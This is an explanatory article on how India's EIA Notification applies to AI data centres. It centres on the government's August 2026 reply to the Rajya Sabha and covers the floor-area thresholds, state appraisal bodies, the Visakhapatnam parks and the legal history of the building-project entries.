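# India's August 2026 statement to Parliament on environmental clearance for AI data centres

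## How does environmental clearance work in India?

Environmental clearance is the government approval that certain kinds of project in India must obtain before construction begins. The Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Notification of 2006, a central government order, lists the projects that need it, including mines, power stations, cement works, ports and large buildings. Data centres are not on the list. On 6 August 2026 the environment ministry told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that AI data centres "do not, per se, require" clearance, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026). They need it only if their floor area or land area is large enough for them to count as building or township projects under the Notification.

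### The Act, the Notification and the list

The Notification's legal basis is Section 3 of the Environment (Protection) Act, 1986, which lets the central government take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect the environment (Income Tax Department, *Power of Central Government to take measures to protect and improve environment*). The government used this power to issue its first impact assessment notification in 1994, and replaced it with the present one in September 2006. The Ministry of Environment and Forests' *EIA Notification 2006 with changes post 2012* (2006) gives the full text, with notes on amendments up to March 2023.

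Under paragraph 2 of the Notification, anyone carrying out a project listed in the schedule must get clearance before starting construction or preparing the land, though they may secure the site first. The rule covers both new projects and expansions that take an existing project past the size limit in the schedule.

The schedule has eight groups, running from mining and power generation to building and construction. Each entry names a type of project and usually gives a size above which it needs clearance. The threshold is in hectares of lease for mines, megawatts for power stations, tonnes a year for cement works, and square metres of floor for buildings. The Notification has no general test of environmental harm, so a project that is missing from the schedule needs no clearance, however much water or power it uses. It may still need other permissions, such as a pollution board's consent.

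The term "data centre" appears nowhere in the schedule, as the lawyer Yashasvi Rathore noted in a February 2026 interview with BOOM, *In India, A Data Centre Can Be Built Without Any Environmental Assessment*. Rathore contrasted this with a coal-fired power station of comparable energy demand, which faces appraisal by the central government, a full impact study and a public hearing. The contrast is fair for the largest coal plants, but those below 500 megawatts ordinarily go to the state authorities. Either way, the schedule lists coal plants explicitly and classifies them by megawatts, while it can cover a data centre only as a building.

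Because the Notification is an order made under an Act, the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. It usually publishes a draft in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal, takes objections for sixty days, and then publishes the final text. The ministry amends the Notification often, so any account of the rules needs a date. It made amendments in January and July 2026. In November, *Centre allows states to clear non-coal mining projects up to 500 hectares* (Choubey, 2026) reported another, which moved some larger mines from central to state appraisal.

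On 29 July 2026 the Supreme Court affirmed that projects must normally get environmental clearance before work starts, and that the government cannot bypass this requirement by executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *How India's law on retrospective environmental clearances evolved* (2026).

A written reply in Parliament, such as the one of 6 August, is a minister's answer to a member's question. It records the government's position but does not change the law, so the ministry would have to amend the Notification to add data centres to the schedule.

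### Categories and stages

The Notification divides listed projects into Category A and Category B, based on how far their effects are likely to spread and how they could affect health and natural and man-made resources. The central government decides on Category A projects. A state body decides on Category B projects, except for some near protected areas, which go to the central government under a rule called the General Condition.

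Category B projects are divided into B1 and B2. B1 projects need an EIA report, a formal study of the project's likely effects on its surroundings, but B2 projects do not. The clearance process has up to four stages, and B2 projects skip the middle two.

| | Category A | Category B1 | Category B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Central government | State authority | State authority |
| Screening | No | Yes | Yes |
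| Scoping | Yes | Yes | No |
| EIA report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public consultation | Yes, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt | No |
| Appraisal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *screening*, a state committee of experts sorts Category B projects into B1 and B2. It reads the application form and uses ministry guidelines to decide whether the nature and location of the project call for further study. The committee does not decide the category of townships and area development projects, because the schedule itself puts them in B1.

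*Scoping* determines what the EIA report must cover, which is set out in a document called the terms of reference. At first, a committee wrote these terms for each project. Since 2015, the ministry has published standard terms for each type of project so that applicants can start the study at once, and the committee can add terms within thirty days. There is no reason for a type of project that isn't listed in the schedule to have its own standard terms.

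*Public consultation* is the stage when people who live near the site can object. The state pollution control board holds a public hearing at or near the site, and the authorities invite written comments from anyone with a plausible stake in the project's environmental effects. Before the hearing, a summary of the EIA report goes on the website, and anyone concerned can ask in writing to inspect the full draft. Afterwards, the applicant must address the material objections in a revised report or a supplement. The board has 45 days to hold the hearing and send in the record. If it fails, another public agency gets a further 45 days. The authorities can drop the hearing if local conditions would prevent residents from speaking freely.

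Public consultation is generally mandatory for Category A and B1 projects, as The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* says. But the Notification exempts several kinds of project, including building projects and townships that contain no Category A activity. A township project is exempt even though it is B1 and needs an EIA report. A data centre that qualifies only as a building or township project therefore needs no public consultation, whatever its size.

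*Appraisal* is the only stage that every application goes through. The expert committee invites the applicant to a meeting, examines the papers there, and recommends either clearance with conditions or refusal with reasons. For a project with an EIA report, the committee has that report and the record of any consultation. For a B2 project, it relies on the application forms, any other validated information and, if it thinks one necessary, a site visit. Applicants for building projects submit a conceptual plan instead of the pre-feasibility report that other applicants supply. Nearly everything the committee knows about a B2 project comes from the applicant, so it may never consider an issue that the forms don't cover.

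The committee has 60 days to finish its appraisal, and the whole process from complete application (or final EIA report) to decision should take no more than 105 days. The deciding authority normally accepts the committee's recommendation. If it disagrees, it must send the case back once with its reasons, after which its own decision is final. If the authority misses its deadline, the applicant may treat the committee's recommendation as the decision, so a project can be cleared without the authority acting. The Notification sets no minimum time for an appraisal, and a committee that is satisfied with the papers can recommend clearance at its first meeting.

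Clearance comes with conditions, and the developer must report every six months on whether it is meeting them. These reports are public. The authority can cancel a clearance if the applicant concealed or falsified information that mattered to the decision.

### Who decides in the states

In each state, the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA, or "the state authority") grants or refuses clearance for Category B projects. The State Level Expert Appraisal Committee (SEAC, or "the state expert committee") screens and appraises the applications and advises the state authority.

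The state authority has three members. One is a serving state official who acts as member-secretary, and the other two are professionals or experts. One of those two must know the EIA process and chairs the authority. The state government nominates all three members, and the central government formally appoints them. The authority's decisions are normally unanimous, but if it decides by majority, it must record the views on each side.

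The central government also appoints the state expert committee, in consultation with the state. The committee must meet at least once a month. It tries to reach a consensus and, if it can't, follows the majority view.

On 13 July 2026 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2026), as it is now called, rewrote the rules on expert committee membership. Terms are now four years instead of three, and members can serve at most two. The committee can have no more than fifteen members, although its chair can bring in outside specialists for a particular case. Members need fifteen years' experience in a relevant field and either a suitable degree or civil service training. Those with a doctorate need only ten years' experience. The fields include environmental measurement, risk assessment, wildlife and forestry, environmental economics, project management and public administration.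 Members must ordinarily be no older than seventy when appointed.

EAS Sarma, a retired senior civil servant who has campaigned against the data centres at Visakhapatnam, told The News Minute that chief ministers choose the members of state authorities, and that by and large the authorities are not very independent. The Notification confirms that state governments nominate the members, but it doesn't show how independently they act once in office. The July amendment gives members some protection, because the central government can now remove them early only on proven charges that affect the fair and efficient working of the body. The amendment's only example of such a charge is delay in processing applications. The member-secretary has less protection, because the central government can replace that official for "administrative reasons" if the state recommends it.

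The same amendment changed what happens when a state has no working authority or committee, usually because their terms have expired and the state has been slow to propose successors. The Ministry of Environment and Forests' original 2006 text treated any Category B project in such a state as Category A. A later amendment sent those projects to the central government but kept them in Category B. Since July 2026, they have stayed in the state and gone to standby bodies set up by the central government. The ministry said that state clearances were coming to a halt and batches of applications were moving to the central government, which delayed projects and hurt investor confidence.

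A companion order from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2026) names the members of these standby bodies by office. The state's chief secretary, its most senior civil servant, ordinarily chairs the standing authority, which also includes the head of the forest service and an official from the environment department. The standing committee that advises the authority has five officials and one technical expert, normally the head of a local institute of technology or that person's nominee. Both bodies can act for six months at a time, with one extension of up to six months.

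ThePrint's *Environment Ministry notifies separate state bodies to fast-track environmental nods* (2026) reported that experts objected to the plan when the ministry published its draft in March, because the members do not have to meet the usual experience requirements. That criticism seems a little harsh on a head of forests or a chief wildlife warden, who will generally know a good deal about the environment. Independence is probably the larger worry, because all three decision-makers are serving officials while a standing authority is in charge, and in a state, their government may be trying to attract the investor whose application they are deciding.

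### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of servers, which are computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The servers run day and night. Operators measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw, in megawatts, rather than by its floor area, according to Mongabay India. India had about 1,500 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2025. The two Google and Adani parks that Andhra Pradesh cleared in April 2026 would together need about 1,626 megawatts, according to The News Minute, with more than 350 diesel generators on standby for power cuts.

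Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Evaporative cooling does this well but consumes a lot of water. A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the servers and a chiller, but the heat still has to leave the site. Dry coolers, which are essentially large radiators with fans, can release it using very little water but generally more electricity. If the site uses evaporative towers instead, it still consumes water even though the inner loop is closed.

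AI data centres have a higher power density than other data centres, meaning they use more electricity per rack or per square metre of floor, because the chips that train and run AI models draw far more power than ordinary servers. Sharad Agarwal, chief executive of the Indian data centre company Sify, told Mongabay India that a data centre could use up to twice as much power for AI as for other work. The resulting heat is hard to remove with air, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. Two data centres with the same floor area can therefore differ widely in the electricity they use and the heat they give off.

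## What exactly did the government tell Parliament?

The statement of 6 August was a written reply from Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior environment minister, to Sudha Murty, an author and philanthropist who sits in the Rajya Sabha. Murty had put four questions, according to The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres*. She asked whether:

1. the ministry had assessed the environmental impact of AI data centres' heavy use of fresh water in water-stressed regions;
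2. it would introduce standalone clearance parameters for data centres, including ways to track how efficiently they use water;
3. the Central Pollution Control Board, the national pollution regulator, was considering specific guidelines on closed-loop recycling or on cooling with treated greywater (lightly used water, such as that from basins and showers);
4. the environment, water and IT ministries had a joint mechanism to keep data centre parks within local groundwater limits.

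ThePrint's *AI data centres do not need environment clearance, Centre tells Parliament* (2026) quotes the reply at the greatest length, though the press reports leave out its question number. The government's central statement was that AI data centres "do not, per se, require" clearance. The words "per se" are important because a data centre can still need clearance if it is large.

Singh said a data centre needs clearance if it is part of a building and construction project (item 8(a) of the Notification's schedule) with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area. It also needs clearance if it is part of a township and area development project (item 8(b)) that covers at least 50 hectares or has at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area. In both cases the state authority decides.

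The rest of the reply was mostly a list of existing rules and the bodies that run them.

### How far the reply answered the questions

Only the question about standalone parameters got even a partial direct answer. Murty had asked whether the ministry would introduce something new, and Singh described existing law. The News Minute took this to mean that the government does not plan a separate framework. That is a fair inference from his reply, but the press reports do not quote Singh on future plans.

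They also contain nothing on tracking water efficiency. This is a little odd, because the government could have cited a relevant standard. News Arena's *India's data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that a day earlier the IT ministry had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the Bureau of Indian Standards had published a standard on water usage effectiveness for data centres. Water usage effectiveness is the number of litres of water a data centre consumes for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computing equipment uses. Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to report the figure, but it settles how to calculate it, which any tracking scheme would need first.

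On fresh water, Singh said that the appraisal of building projects considers "availability of freshwater particularly in water-stressed regions", a water balance report (an account of the water that enters and leaves the site) and the generation and reuse of greywater. Officials carry out this appraisal one application at a time, and only for projects large enough to need clearance. Murty had asked whether the ministry had assessed the effect of data centres on regions that are short of water. The accounts of the reply mention no such assessment, no figure for water use and no list of regions at risk. Singh would presumably have cited a study if he had one, so there probably isn't one, but he did not say so.

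The question about recycled cooling water fell within the remit of Singh's ministry, which oversees the Central Pollution Control Board. He answered by citing the District Cooling Guidelines, issued in 2023 by the Bureau of Energy Efficiency, which comes under the power ministry. They recommend using treated water "wherever feasible" to replace the water that cooling towers lose, mainly through evaporation. The guidelines cover systems that supply chilled water to several buildings from a central plant, so data centres were not their main subject, although Singh called their measures "particularly relevant" to large facilities with heavy cooling needs. Nothing in the coverage indicates whether the pollution board was considering its own guidelines.

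Singh did not answer yes or no to Murty's question about groundwater. He pointed to groundwater guidelines from the Ministry of Jal Shakti, the water ministry, which date from September 2020 and were last updated in March 2023, according to NDTV's *In Parliament, Centre Lists Water Usage, Environmental Norms For Data Centres*. He also mentioned a working group on "Resilience, Innovation & Efficiency", which the IT ministry had set up for the India AI Impact Summit to cover the energy use, water use and environmental resilience of AI infrastructure. The guidelines belong to only one ministry, though the working group could conceivably bring the three ministries together. But no account of the reply gives the group a role in deciding where data centre parks go or how much groundwater they may draw, so the answer to Murty's question is probably no.

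Singh added that the Water Act of 1974 and the Air Act of 1981 regulate the use and discharge of water at data centres during construction and operation, and that state pollution control boards monitor compliance. Although the Air Act deals with air pollution, officials often mention the two Acts together because the same boards enforce both.

### Opposite headlines from the same reply

Business Standard ran the story at 4.26 that afternoon under the headline "AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance". Three and a half hours later, the news agency IANS published *Large AI data centres require environmental clearance* (2026). Someone who saw only the headlines would think one of the reports was wrong.

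Both headlines are accurate. Business Standard led with Singh's general position, and IANS with the circumstances in which he said clearance is needed anyway. The word "standalone" makes the first headline correct, because there is no clearance requirement for data centres as such. The word "large" makes the second correct, because a data centre with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area needs clearance, as a shopping centre of that size would. "Large" here refers to floor or land area, so a compact data centre that draws a great deal of power is not large in this sense.

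The IANS headline is more useful to a company planning a big campus, which will have to apply for clearance. Business Standard's is more useful to anyone asking whether Indian law treats data centres as a distinct kind of project. ThePrint's headline omits both qualifying words, so on its own it is wrong about every data centre above the threshold, although the line beneath it mentions building projects.

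IANS also misreported the threshold for township projects, saying they need clearance if their built-up area is "less than" 150,000 square metres. The correct threshold is 150,000 square metres or more. The agency probably took the upper limit of item 8(a), which covers buildings below 150,000 square metres, and applied it to townships, which fall under item 8(b). ThePrint, Business Standard and NDTV all reported the threshold correctly.

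The slip in The News Minute is easier to miss and could mislead people more. Its report describes data centres below 150,000 square metres, which fall under item 8(a), and larger ones, which fall under item 8(b), then says that "in the latter case" they would require prior clearance. A reader would conclude that a data centre of 100,000 square metres can go ahead without it. In fact, projects under both entries need clearance from the same state authority. The review is deeper from 150,000 square metres upwards, because a township project needs an EIA report and an ordinary building project does not. The News Minute also leaves out the lower limit of 20,000 square metres, which determines whether a building needs clearance at all.

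NDTV reported the numbers correctly but made the system sound stricter than Singh did. It said state authorities "mandate strict measures" on greywater. ThePrint quotes the ministry as saying that "appropriate environmental safeguards are prescribed", which lets each authority decide how strict to be.

### Earlier answers in 2026

By 6 August, ministers had already answered at least four questions that year on data centres and the environment. Madras Courier's *AI Data Centres & Water Governance* describes three of them, from February to April. All three were unstarred questions, which ministers answer in writing with no follow-up in the chamber.

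On 6 February Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, answered Question 866. He said that AI data centres had to comply with existing energy efficiency frameworks, the energy code for buildings, and the rules on drawing, recycling, reusing and discharging water. He also cited the working group that Singh would mention six months later. Madras Courier objected that one of these frameworks, a star rating scheme run by the Bureau of Energy Efficiency, is voluntary. The scheme also relies on power usage effectiveness, which compares a data centre's total electricity use with that of its computing equipment and does not measure water use. This is a good objection to the star rating, but it does not apply to the water rules that Prasada also named.

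Raj Bhushan Choudhary, a junior water minister, told the Rajya Sabha in answer to Question 4074 that no concerns had been received about water consumption by data centres. The reports don't date his answer, but he probably gave it in late March, since Question 4396 came up on 2 April. Construction World's *Water Consumption by Data Centres in the Country* attributes the statement to the IT ministry, so Choudhary seems to have been passing on what that ministry had told him.

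That makes the answer weaker than it sounds, because the IT ministry promotes the data centre industry, and a farmer whose well was running dry would be far more likely to complain to a local official or a state board. Even if nobody had complained anywhere, this would not show that data centres were having no effect, particularly when many were still being planned.

Choudhary also said that the government's priority was to help companies set up data centres, and that newer cooling methods were making the centres more water-efficient. One method he named, adiabatic cooling, works by evaporating water, though generally less than a conventional cooling tower does.

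The environment ministry's answer of 2 April matters most for understanding the August reply. PRS Legislative Research, an Indian group that tracks Parliament, lists the question as Sangeeta Yadav's, titled "Environmental implications of AI". Singh answered this one too, telling the Rajya Sabha that data centres and AI facilities were not "per se" covered by the EIA Notification, but that building projects housing them needed clearance under item 8(a) if they had more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area. He said such clearances carried conditions on energy efficiency, water conservation and the reuse of treated wastewater.

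In August, the minister repeated his earlier answer to the same house, including the Latin wording, and added the township threshold and a longer list of other rules. He seems to have left out his April statement that the government was aware of the environmental impacts of AI infrastructure, including its energy use, water use and electronic waste, which was reported in Down To Earth's *As told to Parliament (April 2, 2026)* (2026). The accounts of the August reply contain no such acknowledgement, even though Murty had asked about impacts directly.

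The 20,000 square metre rule predated both answers. Yashasvi Rathore had explained it in the BOOM interview in February. The August reply restated the law and changed nothing for developers.

### The statement earlier that week

Business Standard reported in the first week of August that the government had said, earlier that week, that existing laws, standards and sectoral policies would govern the environmental footprint of data centres, "rather than an AI-specific regulatory framework". This statement, the only one that week that may have been new, goes further than Singh's reply because it covers what the government intends as well as what the law requires.

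The report does not identify the statement. It was probably the written answer mentioning the water standard that Prasada gave the Lok Sabha on Wednesday 5 August. News Arena's account of that answer lists many measures, including schemes to promote renewable energy, a new law on nuclear power, standards for efficient power use and cooling, and two building codes with provisions on energy and water. The government said these measures together provide a framework for managing the electricity use, carbon emissions and water use of AI infrastructure as it grows.

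Prasada does not rule out AI-specific rules in that account. The contrast with an "AI-specific regulatory framework" may be Business Standard's summary of an answer that only listed what already existed. The government's position is clear enough in practice, because ministers have responded to every question about new rules by citing existing ones. But the evidence that it has decided against a separate framework is one newspaper's paraphrase and an inference from Singh's reply. A minister could easily announce a new rule later without contradicting anything on the record.

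The 5 August answer also stated that data centre capacity had risen from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575 megawatts. Paul (2026) also records this figure in *As told to Parliament (August 5, 2026)*.

### Answers since August

The IT ministry gave the Rajya Sabha a nearly identical answer, which Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres through energy-efficient and clean energy* reported in mid-August. The ministry may have been answering a 7 August question, listed by PRS Legislative Research, on data centres and cloud services for export. The minister said that data centres' current capacity was less than 1% of India's installed power capacity. He also cited an estimate from the Central Electricity Authority, the government's technical adviser on power, that their demand would reach about 17,000 megawatts by 2031–32. That is nearly eleven times the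 current capacity. On water, he repeated what ministers had been saying since the spring, that needs depend on the cooling technology and that the water ministry's guidelines control groundwater extraction.

The government returned to the subject outside Parliament on 15 September, when it tried to calm fears about water supplies, according to the headline of Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026). Less than six months after Choudhary's answer, the government could no longer say that it had heard no concerns.

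Parliament next met on 30 November for a brief sitting on essential government business, according to IANS's *Parliament to reconvene on Nov 30 for essential business* (2026). Members passed three bills on redrawing constituencies and reserving seats for women, and the president formally closed the session on 4 December. As of 5 December 2026, the winter session had not begun, so it had produced no answers on data centres. It will run from 21 to 30 December, with a break for Christmas, according to IANS's *Winter Session of Parliament to commence on Dec 21*.

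## Which data centres need clearance, and why does floor area decide?

The EIA Notification normally covers data centres only through its entries for buildings and townships, which apply based on size alone. A company could therefore double a data centre's planned electricity and water use without changing whether it needs clearance, as long as the buildings and site stayed the same size.

### The wording of items 8(a) and 8(b)

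The current wording dates from 29 January 2025 and appears in the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Environment Impact Assessment Notification 2006 and Subsequent Amendments* (2006), an official consolidated text. Item 8(a) applies to building and construction projects with "≥ 20,000 sq.m. and < 1,50,000 sq. m. of built up area" (1,50,000 is the Indian way of writing 150,000). Item 8(b) applies to townships and area development projects "Covering an area ≥ 50 ha and/or" having at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area. Either measure is enough, so a 60-hectare campus would fall under item 8(b) even if its buildings had only 15,000 square metres of built-up area.

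The consolidated text is current only to March 2025, but Singh gave Parliament the same thresholds in August 2026, according to NDTV.

| Size of project | Entry and category | EIA report | Public consultation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 sq m of built-up area, on less than 50 hectares | None | No | No | Nobody, as it needs no clearance |
| 20,000 to under 150,000 sq m, on less than 50 hectares | Item 8(a), usually B2 | No, if B2 | No | State authority |
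| 150,000 sq m or more, or 50 hectares or more | Item 8(b), always B1 | Yes | No | State authority |

Item 8(a) projects are usually classed as B2, but not automatically, because the state expert committee screens each one. Two of the Google and Adani parks at Visakhapatnam were processed as B2, according to The News Minute. The committee considers a project's nature and location, so it could perhaps ask for an EIA report from a data centre with an unusually high power demand, if the ministry's guidelines allow it.

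Even the largest item 8 projects are exempt from public consultation, unless the development contains a Category A project or activity. This condition could matter for a data centre that generates its own power.

A developer building less than 20,000 square metres may still need a pollution board's consent. Himachal Pradesh's pollution control board puts building projects of 5,000 to 20,000 square metres that aren't connected to a terminal sewage treatment plant in its "Green" category, which is for less polluting activities.

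A data centre park of more than 500 hectares might fall under item 7(c), which covers industrial estates and parks, instead of item 8. An estate that large needs clearance even if none of the industries inside it is on the schedule. A smaller estate with no listed industries falls under item 8 if its buildings or land are large enough. Item 7(c) has no blanket exemption from public consultation for the estate itself, so a very large park is one of the few kinds of data centre project that could face a public hearing. The three Visakhapatnam sites together cover about 601 acres (243 hectares), less than half the 500-hectare threshold.

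### What counts as built-up area

Item 8(a) defines built-up area as "the built up or covered area on all floors put together", including basements and service areas. A developer must therefore count every storey of server halls, and also indoor plant rooms, battery rooms, offices and loading bays. The definition covers everything proposed in the project, so several buildings on one campus count together.

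Equipment in the open air does not count towards floor area. In March 2013, then environment minister Jayanthi Natarajan said in a written answer, the Lok Sabha's *Amendment in EIA Notifications* (2013), that developers should leave out any area that is uncovered or open to the sky, including ducts and cut-outs. She was explaining a definition from April 2011 that is almost word for word the same as the present one, so her answer is probably still a good guide.

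Her reason was that buildings need such openings for light and ventilation. She was evidently thinking of courtyards and air shafts rather than industrial equipment. But a data centre often keeps much of its heaviest equipment outdoors or on the roof, including chillers, cooling towers and transformers. On her reading, none of the space this equipment occupies counts towards the 20,000 square metres. Diesel generators are harder to classify because they often stand outside in weatherproof enclosures, and it is unclear from both the definition and the answer whether an enclosure is a "covered area".

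The original 2006 entry measured facilities open to the sky by their "activity area", according to the old wording reproduced in *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2025), the Supreme Court of India's main judgment on item 8. A yard full of chillers could well have counted under that wording. Since the 2011 change, open land has mattered only for the 50-hectare test in item 8(b). That test is a weak substitute because fifty hectares is 500,000 square metres, twenty-five times the floor area at which a building needs clearance.

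### Why the schedule uses floor area

Floor area is a sensible measure for the projects that item 8 was written for, such as housing blocks and shopping centres, because officials can use it to make a reasonable guess at most of their effects. More floor generally means more people, who use water, produce sewage and rubbish, and arrive in cars. It also means more digging, concrete and dust during construction.

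Floor area is a workable measure for the construction of a data centre but not for its operation. Few people work there, and its electricity use depends on how many chips the operator installs and how heavily they are used. Yashasvi Rathore, the lawyer interviewed by BOOM, said that the building clearance process covers dust, drainage and landscaping, but not how much power a site will draw from a coal-heavy grid over twenty years. This slightly overstates the problem, because the application form includes electricity demand in megawatts and water in kilolitres per day. But Rathore is right that the thresholds take no account of either figure.

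An operator can also greatly increase a building's power use after construction by replacing ordinary servers with AI servers. Because this adds no floor area, the state authority would have no reason under item 8 to review the project again.

### How much power fits below the threshold

The Visakhapatnam papers give some idea of how much electricity a small building could use without needing clearance. The two parks that the state authority cleared in April 2026 declared about 149,000 square metres of built-up area each, or 298,000 together, and a combined power requirement of 1,626 megawatts, according to The News Minute. The average density is:

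1,626,000 kilowatts ÷ 298,000 square metres ≈ 5.5 kilowatts per square metre

At that density, a building just under 20,000 square metres could draw about 109 megawatts without environmental clearance. That is about 7% of the data centre capacity the government said India had in August 2026. An air-conditioned office block of the same size might draw around two megawatts at its peak.

A third park planned at Visakhapatnam would have a lower power density. *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*, an objection that the Human Rights Forum, a civil rights group, sent to the state expert committee in May 2026, puts the park's demand at 512 megawatts and its built-up area at 122,859 square metres. That is about 4.2 kilowatts per square metre. At that density, a building just under the threshold could draw about 83 megawatts.

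These figures are rough. The areas and power demands are planned values from the developer's applications, not measurements. The papers for the two cleared parks also describe each one as a 1-gigawatt data centre. Taken literally, that would raise the total from 1,626 megawatts to 2,000 and the density from 5.5 kilowatts per square metre to 6.7. But the Tarluvada clearance refers to a first phase. If the declared floor area covers only that phase while the power figure covers the whole development, the true density is lower than 5.5.

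A large campus also can't simply be scaled down, because a small building needs its own offices, corridors and control rooms, which take up a bigger share of the floor. It would also need a high-voltage connection and enough outdoor space for cooling equipment and generators. The 109 megawatts is therefore an estimate of what the rule might allow, and nothing in the Visakhapatnam papers suggests that anyone is planning such a building.

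A developer may not have much reason to try, because clearance under item 8(a) can be quick. The two Visakhapatnam parks applied for clearance on 9 April and received it on 18 April. A developer probably gains more by staying below 150,000 square metres, since a project that reaches that size needs an EIA report. At 5.5 kilowatts per square metre, a single project could reach about 818 megawatts while staying below that threshold.

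### Power plants in the same schedule

Under item 1(d) of the schedule, a thermal power plant that burns coal, lignite, naphtha or gas is in Category B from about 5 megawatts and in Category A from 500. For most other fuels, Category B also starts at 5 megawatts, but Category A starts at 100. Biomass and municipal waste have their own limits. These figures come from the consolidated text from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change.

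A 109-megawatt gas plant would therefore need clearance from the state authority, and an oil-fired plant of the same size would need it from the central government. A data centre drawing that much power might not need clearance at all. At the Visakhapatnam density, a 5-megawatt data centre would fit into about 900 square metres, roughly the size of a small supermarket.

The comparison is imperfect because a power station burns fuel on its own site, whereas a data centre on the grid causes most of its emissions at power stations elsewhere, which may have gone through clearance themselves. It is therefore consistent to regulate the power station more strictly. But a large data centre also gives off heat and diesel fumes on its own site, so the two differ less in their local effects than in the rules they face.

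### Can on-site generation trigger clearance?

A data centre that ran its own gas turbines as its main power supply would probably need clearance for them, however small its buildings were. Item 1(d) covers "Thermal Power Plants" without distinguishing between those that sell electricity and those that supply their owner. The notes to the entry for metal industries support this reading, because they exempt some power plants inside metalworks but not those that fall under item 1(d). The ministry evidently thought a power plant could need clearance even when it was part of another business.

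The same would apply to a nuclear reactor, because item 1(e) puts all nuclear power projects in Category A. The schedule has no entry for solar or wind power, so panels on the roof or in a neighbouring field would not trigger clearance by themselves.

Standby diesel generators are the difficult case, and Indian data centres plan to install them in large numbers. The two cleared parks at Visakhapatnam would have about 354 of them, with a total capacity of 971.5 megawatts, according to the Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks*. If these counted as thermal power plants under item 1(d), diesel would come under "all other fuels" and the Category A threshold would be 100 megawatts. On average, each park would have nearly five times that.

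The state authority cleared both parks as buildings. In its objection to the third park, the Human Rights Forum complained that the application did not account for a "captive diesel power station" of about 279 megawatts, which would burn 110 kilolitres of fuel an hour when running. The letter did not cite item 1(d), but such an argument would have to rely on that entry.

The argument has some merit. The notes to item 1(d) exempt small biomass plants and plants that run on waste heat, but contain no exemption for standby power. Someone reading the entry literally could conclude that the ministry had considered exemptions and decided against this one.

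Many hospitals, airports and office complexes also have several megawatts of diesel generators. If standby generators counted as power plants, each of these sites would need a power station clearance once its generators reached 5 megawatts, and it is hard to believe that the ministry intended this. Generators that run for a few hours a year during power cuts also differ from a plant that runs every day. Officials can already consider them when they appraise a building project, because the application form asks about emissions from burning fossil fuels in stationary sources.

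Standby generators probably do not trigger clearance by themselves, but the wording leaves room for a challenge. If one succeeded, a data centre whose generators counted as a Category A power plant would need clearance from the central government. It could also lose its exemption from public consultation, which covers only developments with no Category A activity.

Storing diesel does not by itself mean a data centre needs clearance. The schedule used to include isolated storage of hazardous chemicals, but the ministry deleted that entry in June 2019. The two cleared parks plan to store 2,520 kilolitres of diesel.

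### How buildings joined the list

The first impact assessment notification, in 1994, covered 32 categories of project and required clearance for those above a certain investment. The limit was 500 million rupees at first and later a billion, according to an affidavit the ministry filed with the National Green Tribunal, the special court that hears appeals against environmental clearances. An amendment of 7 July 2004 extended the requirement to some kinds of construction.

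An investment test would suit AI data centres better than floor area does, since expensive chips make them costly for their size. But that test alone would not have made them need clearance, because a project also had to belong to a listed category.

The 2006 Notification introduced the present floor and land limits for buildings. The Supreme Court later found the definition of built-up area unclear in a case about a park near a bird sanctuary at Noida, outside Delhi. The ministry adopted a new definition in April 2011.

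The ministry came closest to naming data centres in item 8 in September 2014, when it published a draft amendment listing the kinds of building covered by item 8(a), including offices, hotels, hospitals and "information technology / software development units / Parks". A data centre would fit fairly comfortably in that last category. The Kerala High Court's *One Earth One Life v. Ministry of Environment, Forests and Climate Change* (2024) reproduces the draft and the final text of 22 December 2014.

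The final version replaced the whole list with a note that item 8(a) did not include industrial sheds, schools, colleges and hostels for educational institutions. These buildings no longer needed clearance, but they had to manage their waste and collect rainwater. The final version kept the draft's line exempting item 8 from the General Condition.

The ministry tried to loosen the rules further over the next few years. A notification in December 2016 would have set up environmental cells in state governments or local authorities and exempted some building projects from needing pollution board consent. The National Green Tribunal struck down those parts a year later. In November 2018 the ministry raised the floor area threshold from 20,000 to 50,000 square metres for most buildings, and to 150,000 for industrial sheds, hospitals and educational buildings. The Delhi High Court suspended the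 change before the end of the month, according to the Supreme Court of India.

At the Visakhapatnam density, a threshold of 50,000 square metres would have let a data centre draw about 273 megawatts without clearance. The consolidated text marks the 2018 notifications as not in force.

### The exemption for industrial sheds

A developer could plausibly have claimed the exemption for industrial sheds and built a data centre of up to 150,000 square metres without clearance. In March 2015 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change defined an industrial shed as a building, of concrete or any other material, used for "housing plant and machinery of industrial units". Its *Clarification regarding Gazette Notification No. S.O. 3252 (E) dated 22.12.2014* repeats this definition, which also covers warehouses. A data centre is largely a building for housing machinery, though whether its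 operator is an "industrial unit" is arguable.

One Earth One Life, an environmental group in Kerala, challenged the December 2014 amendment in court in 2016. The case moved slowly, mainly because the ministry kept asking for more time, and it did not formally reply until January 2024. In September 2020, before the ministry replied, the court suspended the exemption for industrial sheds and educational buildings for two months.

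On 6 March 2024 the Kerala High Court quashed the whole amendment because of how the ministry had made it. The draft shown to the public contained no exemption for industrial sheds, so nobody had a chance to object to one. In the final text, the ministry also stated that it had received no objections to the draft, when it had received many. The ministry said this was a typographical error. It had tried to correct the statement in 2016, but the law ministry told it that it could not amend the notification.

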